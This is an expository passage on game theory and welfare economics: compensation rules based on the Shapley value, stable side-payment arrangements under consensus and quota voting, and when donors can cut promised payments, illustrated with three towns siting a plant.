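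Additivity avoids the agenda problem that arises under exact compensation. If the best site for an airport does not depend on where the plant goes, the towns will get the same total payoffs whether they decide the two together or separately. Chambers and Green warn that rules without this property invite complex manipulation of the agenda. Additivity does not apply when the decisions interact, for example because a regulation sets a minimum distance between the airport and the plant.

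Many rules still satisfy additivity. Green (2005), in *Compensatory Transfers in Two-Player Decision Problems*, characterised one family of them for two people. Each person names an alternative and claims how much more they value it than the chosen option, minus t times the total value the group would lose by switching. The person whose largest claim is smaller pays the other half the difference between their largest claims. In the power-plant case, city 2 values site B by 2 more than the chosen site, but switching would lose the cities 4 in total, so city 2 can claim 2 − 4t. City 1 already has its favourite and claims nothing. With t = 0, city 1 pays 1, as before. With t = 1/4 it pays 0.5, and once t reaches 1/2 it pays nothing.

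The penalty is appealing because it seems odd to compensate someone in full for missing out on a wasteful project. Chambers and Green extend it to any number of people by taxing each group's claim at rate t before computing the Shapley value. For the three towns, a rate of 2 or more removes every transfer and leaves (14, 3, 3), the laissez-faire result.

Monotonicity excludes every such rule with a positive t. If t is 1/4 in the power-plant case, city 1 pays 0.5 and ends with 7.5. If city 1's value for site B then rises from 2 to 5, switching to B would reduce the cities' total value by only 1, so city 2's claim rises from 1 to 1.75. City 1 now pays 0.875 and ends with 7.125, so it is worse off because its value for the rejected site rose. With t = 0, it ends with 7 in both cases.

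The proof generalises this example. Under efficiency, continuity and additivity, every rule is built from the claims of weighted groups, in which one participant's value may count for more than another's. The taxed claims give group members a weight of 1 + t and outsiders a weight of t. Curello and Jindani show that monotonicity leaves only groups whose members have equal weight and whose outsiders have none. Anonymity and the dummy property then determine how much each group's claim contributes, which gives the Shapley formula. Anyone who rejects the result has to reject an axiom, and additivity seems the easiest to doubt, because a group may reasonably want to offset one member's loss against the same member's gain elsewhere.

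### The three towns

Towns 1, 2 and 3 can claim 14, 10 and 4 respectively on their own. Towns 1 and 2 can together claim 17, as can towns 1 and 3, because a plant at A is best for both pairs. Towns 2 and 3 can together claim 14, from a plant at B. All three together can claim 20.

| Town | Adds to nobody | Adds to one other town, on average | Adds to both others | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | (7 + 13)/2 = 10 | 6 | 10 |
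| 2 | 10 | (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 4 | (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

Town 1 pays 4, of which 3.5 goes to town 2 and 0.5 to town 3. Town 2 gets much more than its loss of 1 because it would have liked the plant at B. Town 3 gets back only half of its loss. It ends with 3.5, less than the 4 it would have with no plant, so it will refuse if it has a veto.

Adding a participant to a group can never raise the group's claim by more than that participant could claim alone, so nobody's payoff exceeds their own claim. Town 3 can claim only 4, its default payoff, so it ends up below its default whenever it adds less than 4 to some group's claim. The same is true of anyone who likes no option better than the default. In Kavner's example, the rule would produce payoffs of (3, 1, 2.5, 1.5, 9), and each loser would recover exactly half of their loss from the change.

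If the towns deleted the default, N, from their table, every claim would stay the same, and so would the division. This fits Curello and Jindani's story, in which a government has already set aside money for a plant and only has to choose the site. It fits less well where each town can walk away.

Suppose instead that any town can block a plant, so a group of fewer than three towns can claim only its members' default payoffs. Each town then adds 4 if it joins first, 4 if it joins second, and 20 − 8 = 12 if it joins third. The average is 20/3, so the same Shapley formula now yields equal gains. The choice between the two divisions depends largely on whether a town's claim should reflect what it would like or what it can enforce.

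*Egalitarian Shapley values* are weighted averages of the Shapley value and an equal division. *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) treats them as a compromise between rewarding contributions and sharing equally. For the towns, a weight of about 16 per cent on equal division is enough to bring town 3 up to 4.

Moulin (1992), in *An Application of the Shapley Value to Fair Division with Money*, considers a stand-alone test for dividing goods, under which no group should receive more than it would get from having all the goods to itself. He finds that the Shapley value passes this test, along with individual rationality and two other axioms, when the goods are close enough substitutes for everyone. For the towns, the corresponding limit is each group's claim. Equal gains exceeds that limit because it would give 6.67 to town 3, although no option is worth more than 4 to that town.

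For a division to pass the test and also be acceptable, town 3 must get exactly 4. Towns 1 and 2 then share 16, with town 2 getting anything from 4 to 10. These divisions range from exact compensation, (12, 4, 4), to (6, 10, 4), where town 2 does as well as it would have with the plant at B.

### Contracts made before the division

Even when everyone knows the values, some of the towns can try to improve their share by changing the problem. Before anyone applies the Shapley rule, towns 2 and 3 might sign a contract under which town 2 pays 1.5 to town 3 if the three towns choose A, and town 3 pays 3.5 to town 2 if they choose anything else. Their joint value for each option stays the same, but town 2's values for (N, A, B) become (7.5, 1.5, 13.5) and town 3's become (0.5, 4.5, 0.5). The Shapley value of the new problem is about (9.33, 6.83, 3.83), so towns 2 and 3 each gain 1/3 and town 1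 loses 2/3.

Chambers and Green prove that with three or more people this can happen under every efficient, additive and continuous rule that ignores constants added to anyone's values. The rule of equal gains over the default avoids this, because a contract between towns 2 and 3 changes neither their joint payoff at the default nor the three towns' surplus. Chambers and Green's theorem does not cover this rule because the rule depends on the default, which Green's formulation leaves out.

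## When can donors cut the payments they promised?

Each rule for dividing the surplus assumed that donors pay what the group agreed. But until the group votes, a donor can change its promise. If town 1 has promised its neighbours more than it takes to win their votes, it can promise less and still get the plant at A. The neighbours would receive less than they expected, but they would be even worse off if they voted against the plant.

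Kavner works out which payments donors can cut in this way when a group decides by consensus. His model is meant for software agents, such as autonomous vehicles that must coordinate their plans, but it fits three towns equally well.

### Promises, then votes

In Kavner's model, participants promise one another payments that depend on which option wins, see all the promises, and then vote. They can revise their promises before the vote but cannot back out of a promise once its option has won. Any group of participants, called a coalition, can change its own members' promises and votes, but not the promises of outsiders. The outsiders see the new promises and vote honestly, ranking the options by the payoffs they would now get. As before, an arrangement is a strong equilibrium if no coalition can make a change that benefits some of its members and harms none. Kavner also requires that nobody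 who takes part in the arrangement does worse than they would have done with no promises. Ties between options are broken in a fixed order, which the examples below assume favours the chosen option b.

The payments depend on which option wins, not on how the recipient voted. If the plant goes to A, town 1 owes town 2 the promised sum even if town 2 argued for B until the last minute. By contrast, *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies an arrangement in which a recipient who departs from the agreed conduct forfeits the money.

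A key technical assumption is that promises cancel along chains, so that at any given option a participant either pays or receives, but never both. For example, suppose that participant 1 promises 2 to participant 2, who promises 3 to participant 3, who promises 4 to participant 1. After cancelling, participant 1 receives 2 and the others pay 1 each. Under this assumption, nobody's net payment can rise unless they agree to it. Short of changing the decision, others can harm a participant only by cutting what they pay that participant.

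### Why nobody gains by going back to the default

Suppose that b has the highest total value and the promises give it full coverage, so every participant likes b at least as much as any other option. Everyone can then vote for b honestly, and b wins.

A single town can still bring back the default by refusing to rank b first. Kavner proves that no coalition profits from doing so. The proof is short if nobody has promised money at the default. Payments among the coalition's members cancel and outsiders pay them nothing, so the members' payoffs at the default add up to the sum of their default values. Each member gets at least its own default value at b, so the default cannot make one member better off than at b without making another worse off.

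Payments promised at the default complicate this slightly. A member who has promised to pay at the default can withdraw the promise, but is then left with only their own default value, which is no higher than their payoff at b. A member who expects to receive money at the default likes b at least as much, even counting that money, and cannot make outsiders pay more. Other members could pay more, but they would then do worse than at b.

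Moving to a third option is even harder, because everyone has to rank it first. Its total is lower than b's, so someone would get less there than they now get at b. That person would vote for it only if the coalition had first cut their payment at b. So the arrangement's stability depends on whether donors can cut payments.

### Three ways to cut a payment

*Slack* is how much a participant's payoff at b exceeds their payoff at their next-best option. Kavner lists three situations in which someone can cut a receiver's payment while b still wins.

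**The receiver has slack.** When town 1 had promised (−10, +8, +2) at A, towns 2 and 3 were each 1 better off there than at their next-best options. Town 1 could cut each payment by 1 on its own, because this changed only its own promises.

**The receiver has no slack, but payments from others raise the receiver's payoff from the next-best option.** Suppose option b is worth 10 to participant 1 and 0 to participant 2, while the default is worth 3 to each. Participant 1 promises participant 2 a payment of 5 at b and 2 at the default.

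| Option | Values | Transfers | Payoffs | Payoffs after the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | (10, 0) | (−5, +5) | (5, 5) | (7, 3) |
| Default | (3, 3) | (−2, +2) | (1, 5) | (3, 3) |

Participant 2 gets 5 either way, so if participant 1 cut only the payment promised at b, participant 2 would vote for the default and participant 1 would end up with 1. But participant 1 can cut both promises by 2 at once. Participant 2 then gets 3 either way and still votes for b, and participant 1 gains 2. The cuts stop there because the 3 that participant 2 still gets at the default is its own value for that option, which nobody can take away.

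The promise at the default did not protect participant 2. It raised the payoff that b had to match, but the person who wanted to pay less at b was free to withdraw it. The same can happen when different people make the promises at b and at the next-best option. A donor who strictly prefers b loses nothing by withdrawing a promise at the next-best option, and whoever saves money at b can give that donor a share of the savings for helping.

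**The donors at the next-best option are indifferent.** An *indifferent donor* is a donor at a rival option who gets the same payoff there as at b. If such a donor withdraws a promise at the rival option, their payoff there rises and they no longer rank b first. The withdrawal works only if their payoff at b rises too. Suppose three participants face the following options, plus a default that is worth 1 to each of them and has no payments.

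| Option | Values | Transfers | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | (6, 6, 3) | (−1, −1, +2) | (5, 5, 5) |
| x | (7, 3, 3) | (−2, 0, +2) | (5, 3, 5) |

Participant 3 is the receiver and has a payoff of 5 at both b and x. Participant 1 is a donor at x and is indifferent between the two options. If participant 1 cuts its promises at b and x by 1 each, the payoffs become (6, 5, 4) at b and (6, 3, 4) at x. All three still rank b first, and participant 1 has gained 1. If participant 2 had taken the saving at b instead, participant 1 would have preferred x, with 6 there and only 5 at b.

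When the receiver is tied with several rival options whose donors are all indifferent, Kavner concludes that a cut requires one donor who is indifferent at all of those options. That donor can withdraw money at each one and collect the saving at b. If the donors are different people, each needs the whole saving, and they cannot all have it.

### A simpler test

That last conclusion overstates the receiver's safety, because a donor can also redirect a promise. Suppose the example has a second rival, y, worth (3, 7, 3), where participant 2 promises to pay 2 to participant 3, so the payoffs are (3, 5, 5). Participant 3 now gets the same payoff from the chosen alternative as from x, where the only donor is participant 1, and from y, where the only donor is participant 2. Both donors are indifferent, and neither pays at both rivals, so by Kavner's conditions nobody can cut participant 3's payment.

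But participants 1 and 2 can cut their promises at b together. Participant 1 redirects 1 unit of the payment it promised at x from participant 3 to participant 2. Participant 2 redirects 1 unit of the payment it promised at y from participant 3 to participant 1. Each then cuts its promise at b by 0.5.

| Option | Payoffs before | Payoffs after |
|---|---|---|
| b | (5, 5, 5) | (5.5, 5.5, 4) |
| x | (5, 3, 5) | (5, 4, 4) |
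| y | (3, 5, 5) | (4, 5, 4) |

Everyone still likes b at least as much as anything else, participant 3 has lost 1, and the other two have gained 0.5 each. The model permits all these steps because participants 1 and 2 changed only their own promises. Participant 2 was 2 worse off at x than at b, and so could receive the redirected 1 at x without preferring x.

Somebody always has such room at an option with a lower total than b, because if everyone liked the two equally, their totals would be the same. If the totals are equal, the donors can redirect the money to whoever collects the saving at b. A single test therefore replaces the three cases. Given full coverage, a receiver's payment is safe exactly when there is an option that the receiver likes as much as b and at which nobody else pays the receiver.

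If the receiver is indifferent between b and an option that doesn't depend on other people's promises, others cannot make that option less attractive to them. Any cut to the payment promised at b then makes the receiver prefer that option, so b loses the unanimous vote. If every tied option depends on other people's promises, those people can withdraw or redirect them.

### Building a scheme that donors cannot cut

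Kavner gives an algorithm that constructs a stable arrangement when the default does not have the highest total value. It starts from the default, where no money changes hands, and works up through the options in order of total value. At each step, anyone who would do worse at the new option than at the previous one receives exactly the difference. Those who would do better fund these payments, but each must keep at least what they had at the previous option.

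For the towns, the order is N (total 12), B (16) and A (20).

1. At N the payoffs are (4, 4, 4).
2. At B the values are (2, 10, 4). Town 1 would lose 2 compared with N, so town 2, which gains 6, promises it 2. The payoffs are (4, 8, 4).
3. At A the values are (14, 3, 3). Town 2 needs 5 to get back to 8 and town 3 needs 1 to get back to 4. Town 1 promises both sums, and the payoffs are (8, 8, 4).

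The transfers are (0, 0, 0) at N, (+2, −2, 0) at B and (−6, +5, +1) at A. No town's payoff falls at any step, so every town likes A at least as much as N or B, and all three can honestly vote for it.

Town 1 cannot gain by paying less than 6. If it takes anything back from town 2, town 2 will prefer B, where it expects 8 after paying town 1, and town 1 cannot lower that 8. If it takes anything back from town 3, town 3 will prefer N, which is worth 4 to it without payments from anyone. Either way, town 1 would end up at the default with 4 instead of 8.

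The same holds for every receiver in every scheme that the algorithm produces. A receiver at b is indifferent between b and the option one step down. If the receiver is also paid at that lower option, they are indifferent between it and the next one down, and so on until an option where they are not paid, which is the default at the latest. These schemes therefore pass both the simpler test and Kavner's own conditions, so the gap in the third case does not affect his proof that a stable arrangement always exists under consensus.

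For options with a lower total than the default, the algorithm instead scales everyone's default payoff down in proportion, so no one prefers such an option to the default. For example, a site with a total of 6 would leave each town with 2 instead of 4.

The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of participants times the number of options. That is very few for three towns, but Kavner points out that it may be far too many when each option is a joint plan with a part for each participant. Ten vehicles with three routes each have 59,049 joint plans.

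### Which divisions survive

The algorithm produces one stable division, but there are others. Town 3 gets exactly 4 in every stable division. It needs at least 4 to vote for A, and no option is worth more than 4 to it without payments from others, so donors could cut anything above 4.

Town 2's share can vary, because B is worth 10 to it. If town 2 promises p at B, to be paid to town 1, it can hold out for 10 − p at A. The stable payoffs at A are

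(6 + p, 10 − p, 4), with p anywhere from 0 to 6.

The algorithm sets p at 2, the amount town 1 needs to be as well off at B as at N. With p = 0, town 1 keeps only 6, and with p = 6 the division is exact compensation, (12, 4, 4). These are the same divisions that passed both the stand-alone test and the test of acceptability. So for the towns, a limit based on fairness coincides with what self-interested donors cannot undo.

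Equal gains is not among them. It would give each town 6.67, but town 1 could immediately cut its payment to town 3 by 2.67. Town 2 could keep its 6.67 by promising to pay 3.33 if B is chosen, which would leave the payoffs at (9.33, 6.67, 4). Town 2 can protect its share this way because it likes a rival option, and town 3 has no such option.

Without B, the towns choose only between N and A. Under equal gains, each neighbour of town 1 gets 6.67 at A and 4 at N, a slack of 2.67. Town 1 can cut its payment to each by that amount, which makes the payoffs (12, 4, 4). Each neighbour then receives 1, exactly its loss, and a further cut would bring back the default.

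The same happens whenever there are only two options and the default has the lower total. Anyone who gains from b before payments has slack if they receive money, and anyone who loses has slack if they receive more than their loss. A stable division therefore compensates each loser exactly and pays gainers nothing, although several gainers may split the cost in different ways. Kavner's example with five participants has a single gainer, so (4, 1, 3, 2, 7) is the only stable division.

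This gives the donors all the bargaining power, which seems too strong a prediction. Town 2 could announce that it will block the plant unless it gets half the surplus, and town 1 might believe it. The model rules out such threats by assuming that outsiders to a coalition always vote honestly. Kavner acknowledges that a participant with a credible threat to stay out could hold out for a better outcome.

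Receivers also do better if the rules stop donors from withdrawing promises at will. *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (Lazrak and Zhang, 2025) assumes that a donor needs the recipient's consent to reduce a promise. Under that assumption, equal gains for N and A would remain in place.

### Testing the characterisation

Kavner combines his results into a theorem. Under the consensus rule, he states, an arrangement is a strong equilibrium that participants would accept in place of the original default if and only if it meets three conditions:

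1. Nobody who takes part is worse off than with honest votes and no promises.
2. The winning option has the highest total value and full coverage.
3. No receiver at the winning option is in any of the three situations that allow a cut.

The conditions are not sufficient as stated, because the example with x and y met all of them and two donors could still profit. They are not necessary either. Suppose two participants value the default at (5, 5) and the only rival at (6, 0), and nobody promises anything. Participant 1 ranks the rival first, participant 2 ranks the default first, and the default remains the choice.

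No coalition can improve on this. The rival wins only if participant 2 accepts it, which takes a payment of at least 5 and leaves participant 1 with at most 1 instead of 5. Yet the default lacks full coverage because participant 1 prefers the rival by 1, so the theorem excludes a stable arrangement. The theorem also conflicts with another proposition in the same paper, which shows that honest voting without promises is a strong equilibrium whenever the default it produces has the highest total.

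The conflict arises because the default wins whenever people don't agree on another option, while any other option wins only if everyone ranks it first. Full coverage is a natural requirement for an option that must win unanimously, but the default can win even if nobody likes it best.

Even for the other options, the requirement depends on honest voting. With transfers of (−2, +1, +1) at A and no promises at B, A lacks full coverage because town 2 prefers B. But town 1 will never vote for B, which would give it 2 instead of 12. If town 2 holds out for B, the towns get N, which gives town 2 the same 4 as A, so it may as well rank A first.

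Suppose that it does. The payoffs are (12, 4, 4), and no coalition can gain by changing anything. If town 1 tries to cut a payment, its neighbours vote honestly and the default stands. The arrangement is a strong equilibrium by Kavner's definition, which allows members of a coalition to vote against their preferences. But it is fragile, because town 2 gains nothing by voting for A and can stop the plant by voting honestly.

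The theorem can be repaired by limiting it to options that beat the default on honest votes and replacing its third condition with the simpler test. Full coverage is then necessary, because honest voters rank an option first only if they like it best. The other conditions are enough for stability. If a coalition tried to move the group to another option, outsiders would insist on at least their current payoffs, because donors among them cannot be made to pay more and receivers among them have an option that others cannot spoil. The coalition's members would also need at least their current payoffs, and one would need more. The total would then have to exceed that of b, which is impossible.

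### When others do not react to a cut

Stability depends on the receivers seeing a cut and responding to it. Kavner tests this by changing one assumption, so that everyone outside the coalition keeps their old vote even if the promises change. He calls this sticky behaviour.

His example has two participants. One option is worth (3, 0) and the default is worth (0, 1). Participant 1 promises to pay 1 if the option wins, and both vote for it, which gives payoffs of (2, 1). In the original model this is stable, because participant 2 would respond to any cut by voting for the default, leaving participant 1 with nothing. With sticky votes, participant 1 cancels the promise, participant 2's vote doesn't change, and the payoffs become (3, 0).

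Participant 2 can then change its vote and bring back the default, with payoffs of (0, 1). Making the original deal again would raise participant 1's payoff to 2 and leave participant 2's at 1, so neither has a reason to refuse, and the cycle repeats. Every other deal between them fails too. If participant 1 has promised to pay anything under the option, it can cancel the promise without losing participant 2's vote. If it has promised nothing, participant 2 gets 0 and does better by voting for the default and cancelling any payment it promised to make there.

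A group that wants payments to last should therefore fix the promises before anyone votes and make them public. If towns 2 and 3 had to vote while town 1 could still revise its offer, an offer of 1 to each would be worth very little. The same is probably true if they vote last but cannot see what town 1 finally signed.

### When promises do not name a recipient

The other change concerns who receives the money. Suppose participants can commit to paying a sum at some option but cannot specify who receives it, as if paying into a common fund. Someone can then redirect the money without the donor's consent, because the donor's net payment does not change. In Kavner's example with three participants, one option is worth (1, 1, 3 + ε), where ε is a small positive amount, and the default is worth (1, 2, 1).

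At the start, participant 3 pays 1 to participant 2 if the option is chosen, and participant 1 pays 1 to participant 3 if the default is chosen. Each of the next steps changes one payment and reverses the decision.

| Deal | Payoffs at the option | Payoffs at the default | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting deal | (1, 2, 2 + ε) | (0, 2, 2) | Option |
| Participant 1's money at the default goes to participant 2 | (1, 2, 2 + ε) | (0, 3, 1) | Default |
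| Participant 3 pays 2 + ε at the option | (1, 3 + ε, 1) | (0, 3, 1) | Option |
| Participant 1's money at the default goes back to participant 3 | (1, 3 + ε, 1) | (0, 2, 2) | Default |

Participant 3 then lowers its payment at the option to 1 again, which returns the group to the starting deal. Whenever the default wins, participant 1's payoff falls from 1 to 0. If participant 1's promise had named participant 3, nobody could have redirected the money without participant 1's agreement, and participant 1 would have refused.

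Kavner concludes that there may be no stable arrangement when recipients are anonymous. The cycle does not establish this, because it shows only that four particular deals replace one another, and participant 1 promises money at the default in all four. If participant 3 instead pays 1 to participant 2 at the option and nobody promises anything at the default, the payoffs are (1, 2, 2 + ε) at the option and (1, 2, 1) at the default. There is then no money at the default to redirect. If anyone diverts part of participant 2's payment at the option, participant 2 votes for the default, where nobody gets more than under the original deal at the option. The deal is therefore stable even when recipients are anonymous.

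## When can a coalition overturn the supported choice?

Cutting a payment leaves the decision unchanged, but a coalition can also try to change the decision. How easily it can do so depends on how many votes it needs. Under the consensus rule it needs everyone's, so town 1 can block a plant at B by not ranking it first. Many groups decide by majority or some other quota, where a coalition can succeed without the votes of unwilling members.

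### A test that covers many voting rules

Kavner looks for a test that does not depend on the details of the voting rule. He considers every rule that treats voters alike, never penalises an option for gaining support and always produces a single winner, and asks when at least one such rule would let a coalition replace a fully covered option b with a rival â.

Everyone likes b at least as much as â, so nobody gains from the move unless somebody redirects money promised at â. A donor who gets strictly less at â than at b will not help, because redirecting the money to someone else leaves that donor worse off than at b. That leaves the indifferent donors, who get the same payoff at both options, and the person who is to benefit, who can take back their own promises. Kavner concludes that a coalition can displace b under some rule exactly when, for some beneficiary j,

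money promised at â by j and by the indifferent donors > U_j(b) − U_j(â).

The right-hand side is what j would lose by leaving b if all the promises stayed as they were.

The scheme that Kavner's algorithm built for the three towns fails this test.

| Option | Values | Transfers | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | (4, 4, 4) | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 4, 4) |
| B | (2, 10, 4) | (+2, −2, 0) | (4, 8, 4) |
| A | (14, 3, 3) | (−6, +5, +1) | (8, 8, 4) |

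Town 2 gets 8 with the plant at A. It also gets 8 with the plant at B, after paying the 2 it has promised there, so it is an indifferent donor at B. Town 2 can also be the beneficiary, because if it withdraws the promise it keeps the 2 and gets 10 at B.

Under consensus this does not help town 2, because town 1 will not vote for B. To show that some other rule would let town 2 succeed, Kavner uses one that selects the unanimous favourite if there is one, and otherwise the first option on a fixed list that at least one voter ranks first. If B heads the list, town 2's own vote is enough. The rule is an odd one for these towns, because town 2 ranks B first even without payments and so would have had its plant from the beginning. Ordinary majority rule would also let town 2 succeed, because it can again withdraw its promise and offer town 3 a payment of 1 at B. Both towns then gain 1 compared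 with A and vote for B.

### The test in one line

Kavner's inequality involves the donors, the beneficiary and the promises at every rival option. His definitions imply a much simpler conclusion, which he does not draw.

Suppose there is an indifferent donor i at â. Then U_i(b) = U_i(â) = u_i(â) + τ_i(â) with τ_i(â) < 0, so u_i(â) > U_i(b). If there are no indifferent donors, the only money that can move is what the beneficiary j has promised, −τ_j(â), and the inequality becomes −τ_j(â) > U_j(b) − U_j(â). Substituting U_j(â) = u_j(â) + τ_j(â) gives u_j(â) > U_j(b). So whenever the test finds a way to displace b, somebody's value for â before payments exceeds their payoff at b.

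The converse also holds. If u_j(â) > U_j(b), full coverage implies that U_j(b) ≥ U_j(â), so j must be paying at â, and must be paying more than the difference between the two payoffs. A fully covered option b is therefore safe under every rule of this kind exactly when

U_i(b) ≥ u_i(a) for every participant i and every rival option a. (4)

There is also a direct argument that (4) protects b. Consider a coalition that wants to move to â. Outsiders will not pay its members more than they have already promised, so a member who receives money at â adds at most U_i(â) to the coalition's total, which is no more than U_i(b). A member who pays at â can withdraw the payment, but then adds only u_i(â), which by (4) is also no more than U_i(b). The members' total at â is therefore at most their total at b, so no member can gain unless another loses.

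Condition (4) is full coverage without the payments promised at the rival options. Those promises made full coverage much cheaper earlier, because they made the rival options less attractive to the people who wanted them. They give no protection here, because the people who made them are the ones with a reason to withdraw them. For the default, where no money changes hands, (4) requires only that b be acceptable, which fits Kavner's result that no coalition profits by returning to the default.

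The money needed is therefore the same as when people can pay only at b. Each participant must get at least the value of their best alternative, so payoffs that satisfy (4) exist exactly when condition (3) holds. The towns meet condition (3) with 2 to spare. The payoffs (6, 10, 4) satisfy (4), and so does any other division that gives the towns at least 4, 10 and 4 respectively. The payoffs (8, 8, 4) fail because town 2 gets 8 at A but values B at 10. Exact compensation, (12, 4, 4), fails by more because town 2 gets only 4.

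Under consensus, the divisions that donors could not cut were (6 + p, 10 − p, 4), with p between 0 and 6. Only p = 0 also satisfies (4). If B were worth 13 to town 2, condition (3) would fail and no division would pass. The towns could still find an arrangement that is stable under consensus, but it would not be stable under every other rule.

Option b is safe under all these rules if (4) holds, but even if (4) fails, b may still be safe under the rule the group actually uses. In the example of ten people with pet projects, an owner gets 2 from the shared project and would get 5 from their own, so (4) fails. But under majority rule, a pet project needs six votes. Six people together get 12 from the shared project and would get only 5 from the pet project, so the owner cannot afford the votes.

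Kavner notes that even deciding whether a given coalition can manipulate the result is NP-hard under rules such as maximin and ranked pairs, so no known method does it quickly in every large case. He therefore offers his test as a filter. In the form of (4), it takes one comparison for each pairing of a participant with a rival option.

### Does the best option always win?

Kavner claims that only an option with the highest total value can be stable under any rule of this kind. In his proof, all the participants together make the best option everyone's favourite, and he infers that the rule elects it. This needs the further assumption that the rule elects any option that is everyone's favourite.

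The three properties he assumes do not guarantee this. A rule that returns "no plant" whatever the towns vote satisfies all three: it treats voters alike, never penalises an option for gaining support, and always selects a single winner. Under this rule no coalition can change the outcome, and the towns can only pass money among themselves, so one can gain only if another loses. No plant is therefore a strong equilibrium, even though its total value is 12 and A's is 20.

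The claim holds if the rule must also elect any option that everyone ranks first. Consensus, majority and the other quota rules all do so. This requirement matters mainly when an outside authority or rule, such as a regulator or a constitution, has removed the best option from the vote.

### Quota rules when members can take back promises

Lazrak and Zhang give a full answer for quota rules, in which a committee chooses between a reform and the status quo. The reform passes if at least κ of the n members vote for it, so n − κ + 1 members can defeat it. They set each member's utility from the status quo to zero and assume that the members' utilities from the reform sum to more than zero. Members make promises that depend on the result and then vote honestly.

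Their first result is an example with no Nash equilibrium. Three members decide by majority on a reform worth −3, 2 and 2 to them, and they can withdraw promises at will. Whatever the members have promised, at least one of them can gain by changing only their own promises.

Lazrak and Zhang prove this by going through the possible cases.

- **The reform fails.** Counting the promises, two members prefer the status quo and one prefers the reform. The three preferences still add up to 1, because promises cancel. The one supporter can therefore promise enough to make every member prefer the reform by 1/3, and gains 1/3 by doing so.
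- **The reform passes and somebody has promised to pay if it does.** If all three members support it, no single vote matters, and the donor can withdraw the promise without changing the result. If the recipient opposes the reform anyway, the donor is paying for nothing. If the recipient's vote is needed but the recipient strictly prefers the reform, the donor can cut the payment a little. In the remaining case one member opposes the reform and another is exactly indifferent, so the opponent can defeat it with a very small offer.
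- **The reform passes and nobody has promised to pay if it does.** The opponent is going to lose 3. A supporter who gains 2 will vote against the reform for 2.5, so the opponent makes that offer and loses only 2.5.

Under majority rule, supporters need to pay someone to protect the reform, but once they have a vote to spare, each payment looks unnecessary. Lazrak and Zhang compare this to a market for votes, where voters who expect to make no difference will sell at any price and drive the price down.

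### Quota rules when withdrawal needs consent

Stability returns if a promised payment can be cut only with the recipient's agreement. Lazrak and Zhang define a coalition to include everyone who changes a promise and everyone whose promised payment falls, and they require all of them to gain. A coalition can then profit only by reversing the decision, because if it kept the decision and cut somebody's payment, the person who loses would have to agree.

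With this restriction, strong equilibria always exist and the reform passes in all of them. Write b for the reform and d for the status quo. A set of promises is stable exactly when

the sum of U_i(b) over C ≥ the sum of U_i(d) over C, for every group C with at least n − κ + 1 members. (5)

If (5) fails for some group, its members have enough votes to defeat b and would have more in total without it. They can vote it down and share the difference so that each of them gains. If (5) holds, no coalition would want to defeat b. Everyone who voted against b, and everyone who paid for those votes, would have to be better off at d than at b. Together they have enough votes to defeat b, so by (5) their total at d is no higher than at b, and they cannot all gain.

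The quota determines which groups can defeat b. Under unanimity, a single member can, so (5) requires b to be acceptable to each member. If one vote is enough to adopt b, only the whole group can defeat it, and (5) reduces to condition (1), which requires b's total to be at least as high as the default's. A lower quota makes (5) easier to satisfy, so any promises that are stable under unanimity are also stable under majority.

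For the committee with gains of −3, 2 and 2, (5) requires each pair's payoffs to sum to at least zero. Without payments, the opponent and either supporter have a total of −1. If each supporter pays the opponent 1, the payoffs become (−1, 1, 1) and that total rises to zero, though the opponent still loses from the reform. The opponent could now offer a supporter at most 1 to switch, which is what the supporter already has. The supporters pay only to stop the opponent from buying a vote, since the reform would have passed without any payment.

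### How much the towns would pay under majority rule

Suppose the three towns vote by majority between a plant at A and no plant (N). The plant is worth 10 more than N to town 1 and 1 less than N to each of the others, so it fails without payments. Town 1 needs one more vote and might expect to get it by paying town 2 its loss of 1.

Transfers of (−1, +1, 0) are not enough to stop towns 2 and 3 from overturning A. The payoffs at A become (13, 4, 3), which gives the two towns 7 in total, but they would have 8 at N, where nobody builds. Town 3 can promise to pay town 2 0.5 at N, which makes the payoffs there (4, 4.5, 3.5). Both towns are then better off at N, so they vote the plant down. Town 1 has to leave them with at least 8 in total at A, so it has to pay 2.

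Town 1 can pay all of this to town 2, which makes the payoffs at A (12, 5, 3). Town 3 still loses 1 and could offer town 2 up to 1 to reject the plant, but even the full amount would only give town 2 the 5 it gets with the plant. Condition (5) holds, so the arrangement is stable. Paying 1 to each neighbour costs town 1 the same and is also stable. With majority voting and enforceable promises, the towns choose the option with the higher total payoff, but that choice may not be acceptable to all of them.

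Lazrak and Zhang show that whenever a reform would fail without payments, the smallest total payment that makes it stable equals the combined losses of its opponents, whatever the quota. The quota affects who gets the money. If the supporters are exactly one vote short, they may be able to favour one opponent over another, so long as no opponent ends up gaining more than any supporter. If they are two or more votes short, each opponent must receive exactly their own loss.

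The freedom can disappear even when the supporters are only one vote short of a majority. In Kavner's example with five participants, the gains from the alternative are (−2, 0, −1, −1, 8). A majority takes three votes, and only two participants do not object. The second participant neither gains nor loses, so would join any two losers left with a combined loss. The cheapest stable payments are therefore the familiar ones, which give the three losers exactly 2, 1 and 1.

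Payments can also go to people who are already in favour. In one of Lazrak and Zhang's examples, a committee of four needs three votes for a reform worth −5, 1, 2 and 10 to its members. Three members favour it, so it fails if one of them changes sides. The first member can offer the second slightly more than 1 to switch. The fourth member can prevent this by promising 3 to the first and 1 to the second, which makes the payoffs (−2, 2, 2, 6). The second member already favours the reform, but is paid because theirs is the cheapest vote for the first member to buy.

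The committee can reach this result in two steps. The first member makes the offer, which would make the reform fail. The fourth member then makes the two promises, the second of which cancels the first member's offer by promising the same amount back. Lazrak and Zhang prove that the cheapest stable payments are often within two steps of a situation with no promises. They also point out that if different coalitions move first, the process may end somewhere else or never settle, so the members may not find a stable arrangement even when one exists.

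The consent requirement also has a drawback. Because donors cannot take back an excessive promise, (5) permits some very lopsided arrangements. Suppose town 1 had promised 9 to each neighbour if the group chooses A. The payoffs would be (−4, 12, 12), leaving town 1 worse off by 8 than with no plant. To escape, it would have to buy a neighbour's vote for N. That neighbour expects 12 at A and gets 4 at N, so town 1 would have to pay at least 8 and would end up with no more than −4.

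Lazrak and Zhang rule out such cases by assuming that the members settle on the smallest total payments that are stable. They argue that smaller promises reduce transaction costs and uncertainty. The assumption is reasonable as a prediction of how people coordinate, but it does not follow from their self-interest, because a recipient who has been promised 9 has no reason to agree to 1.

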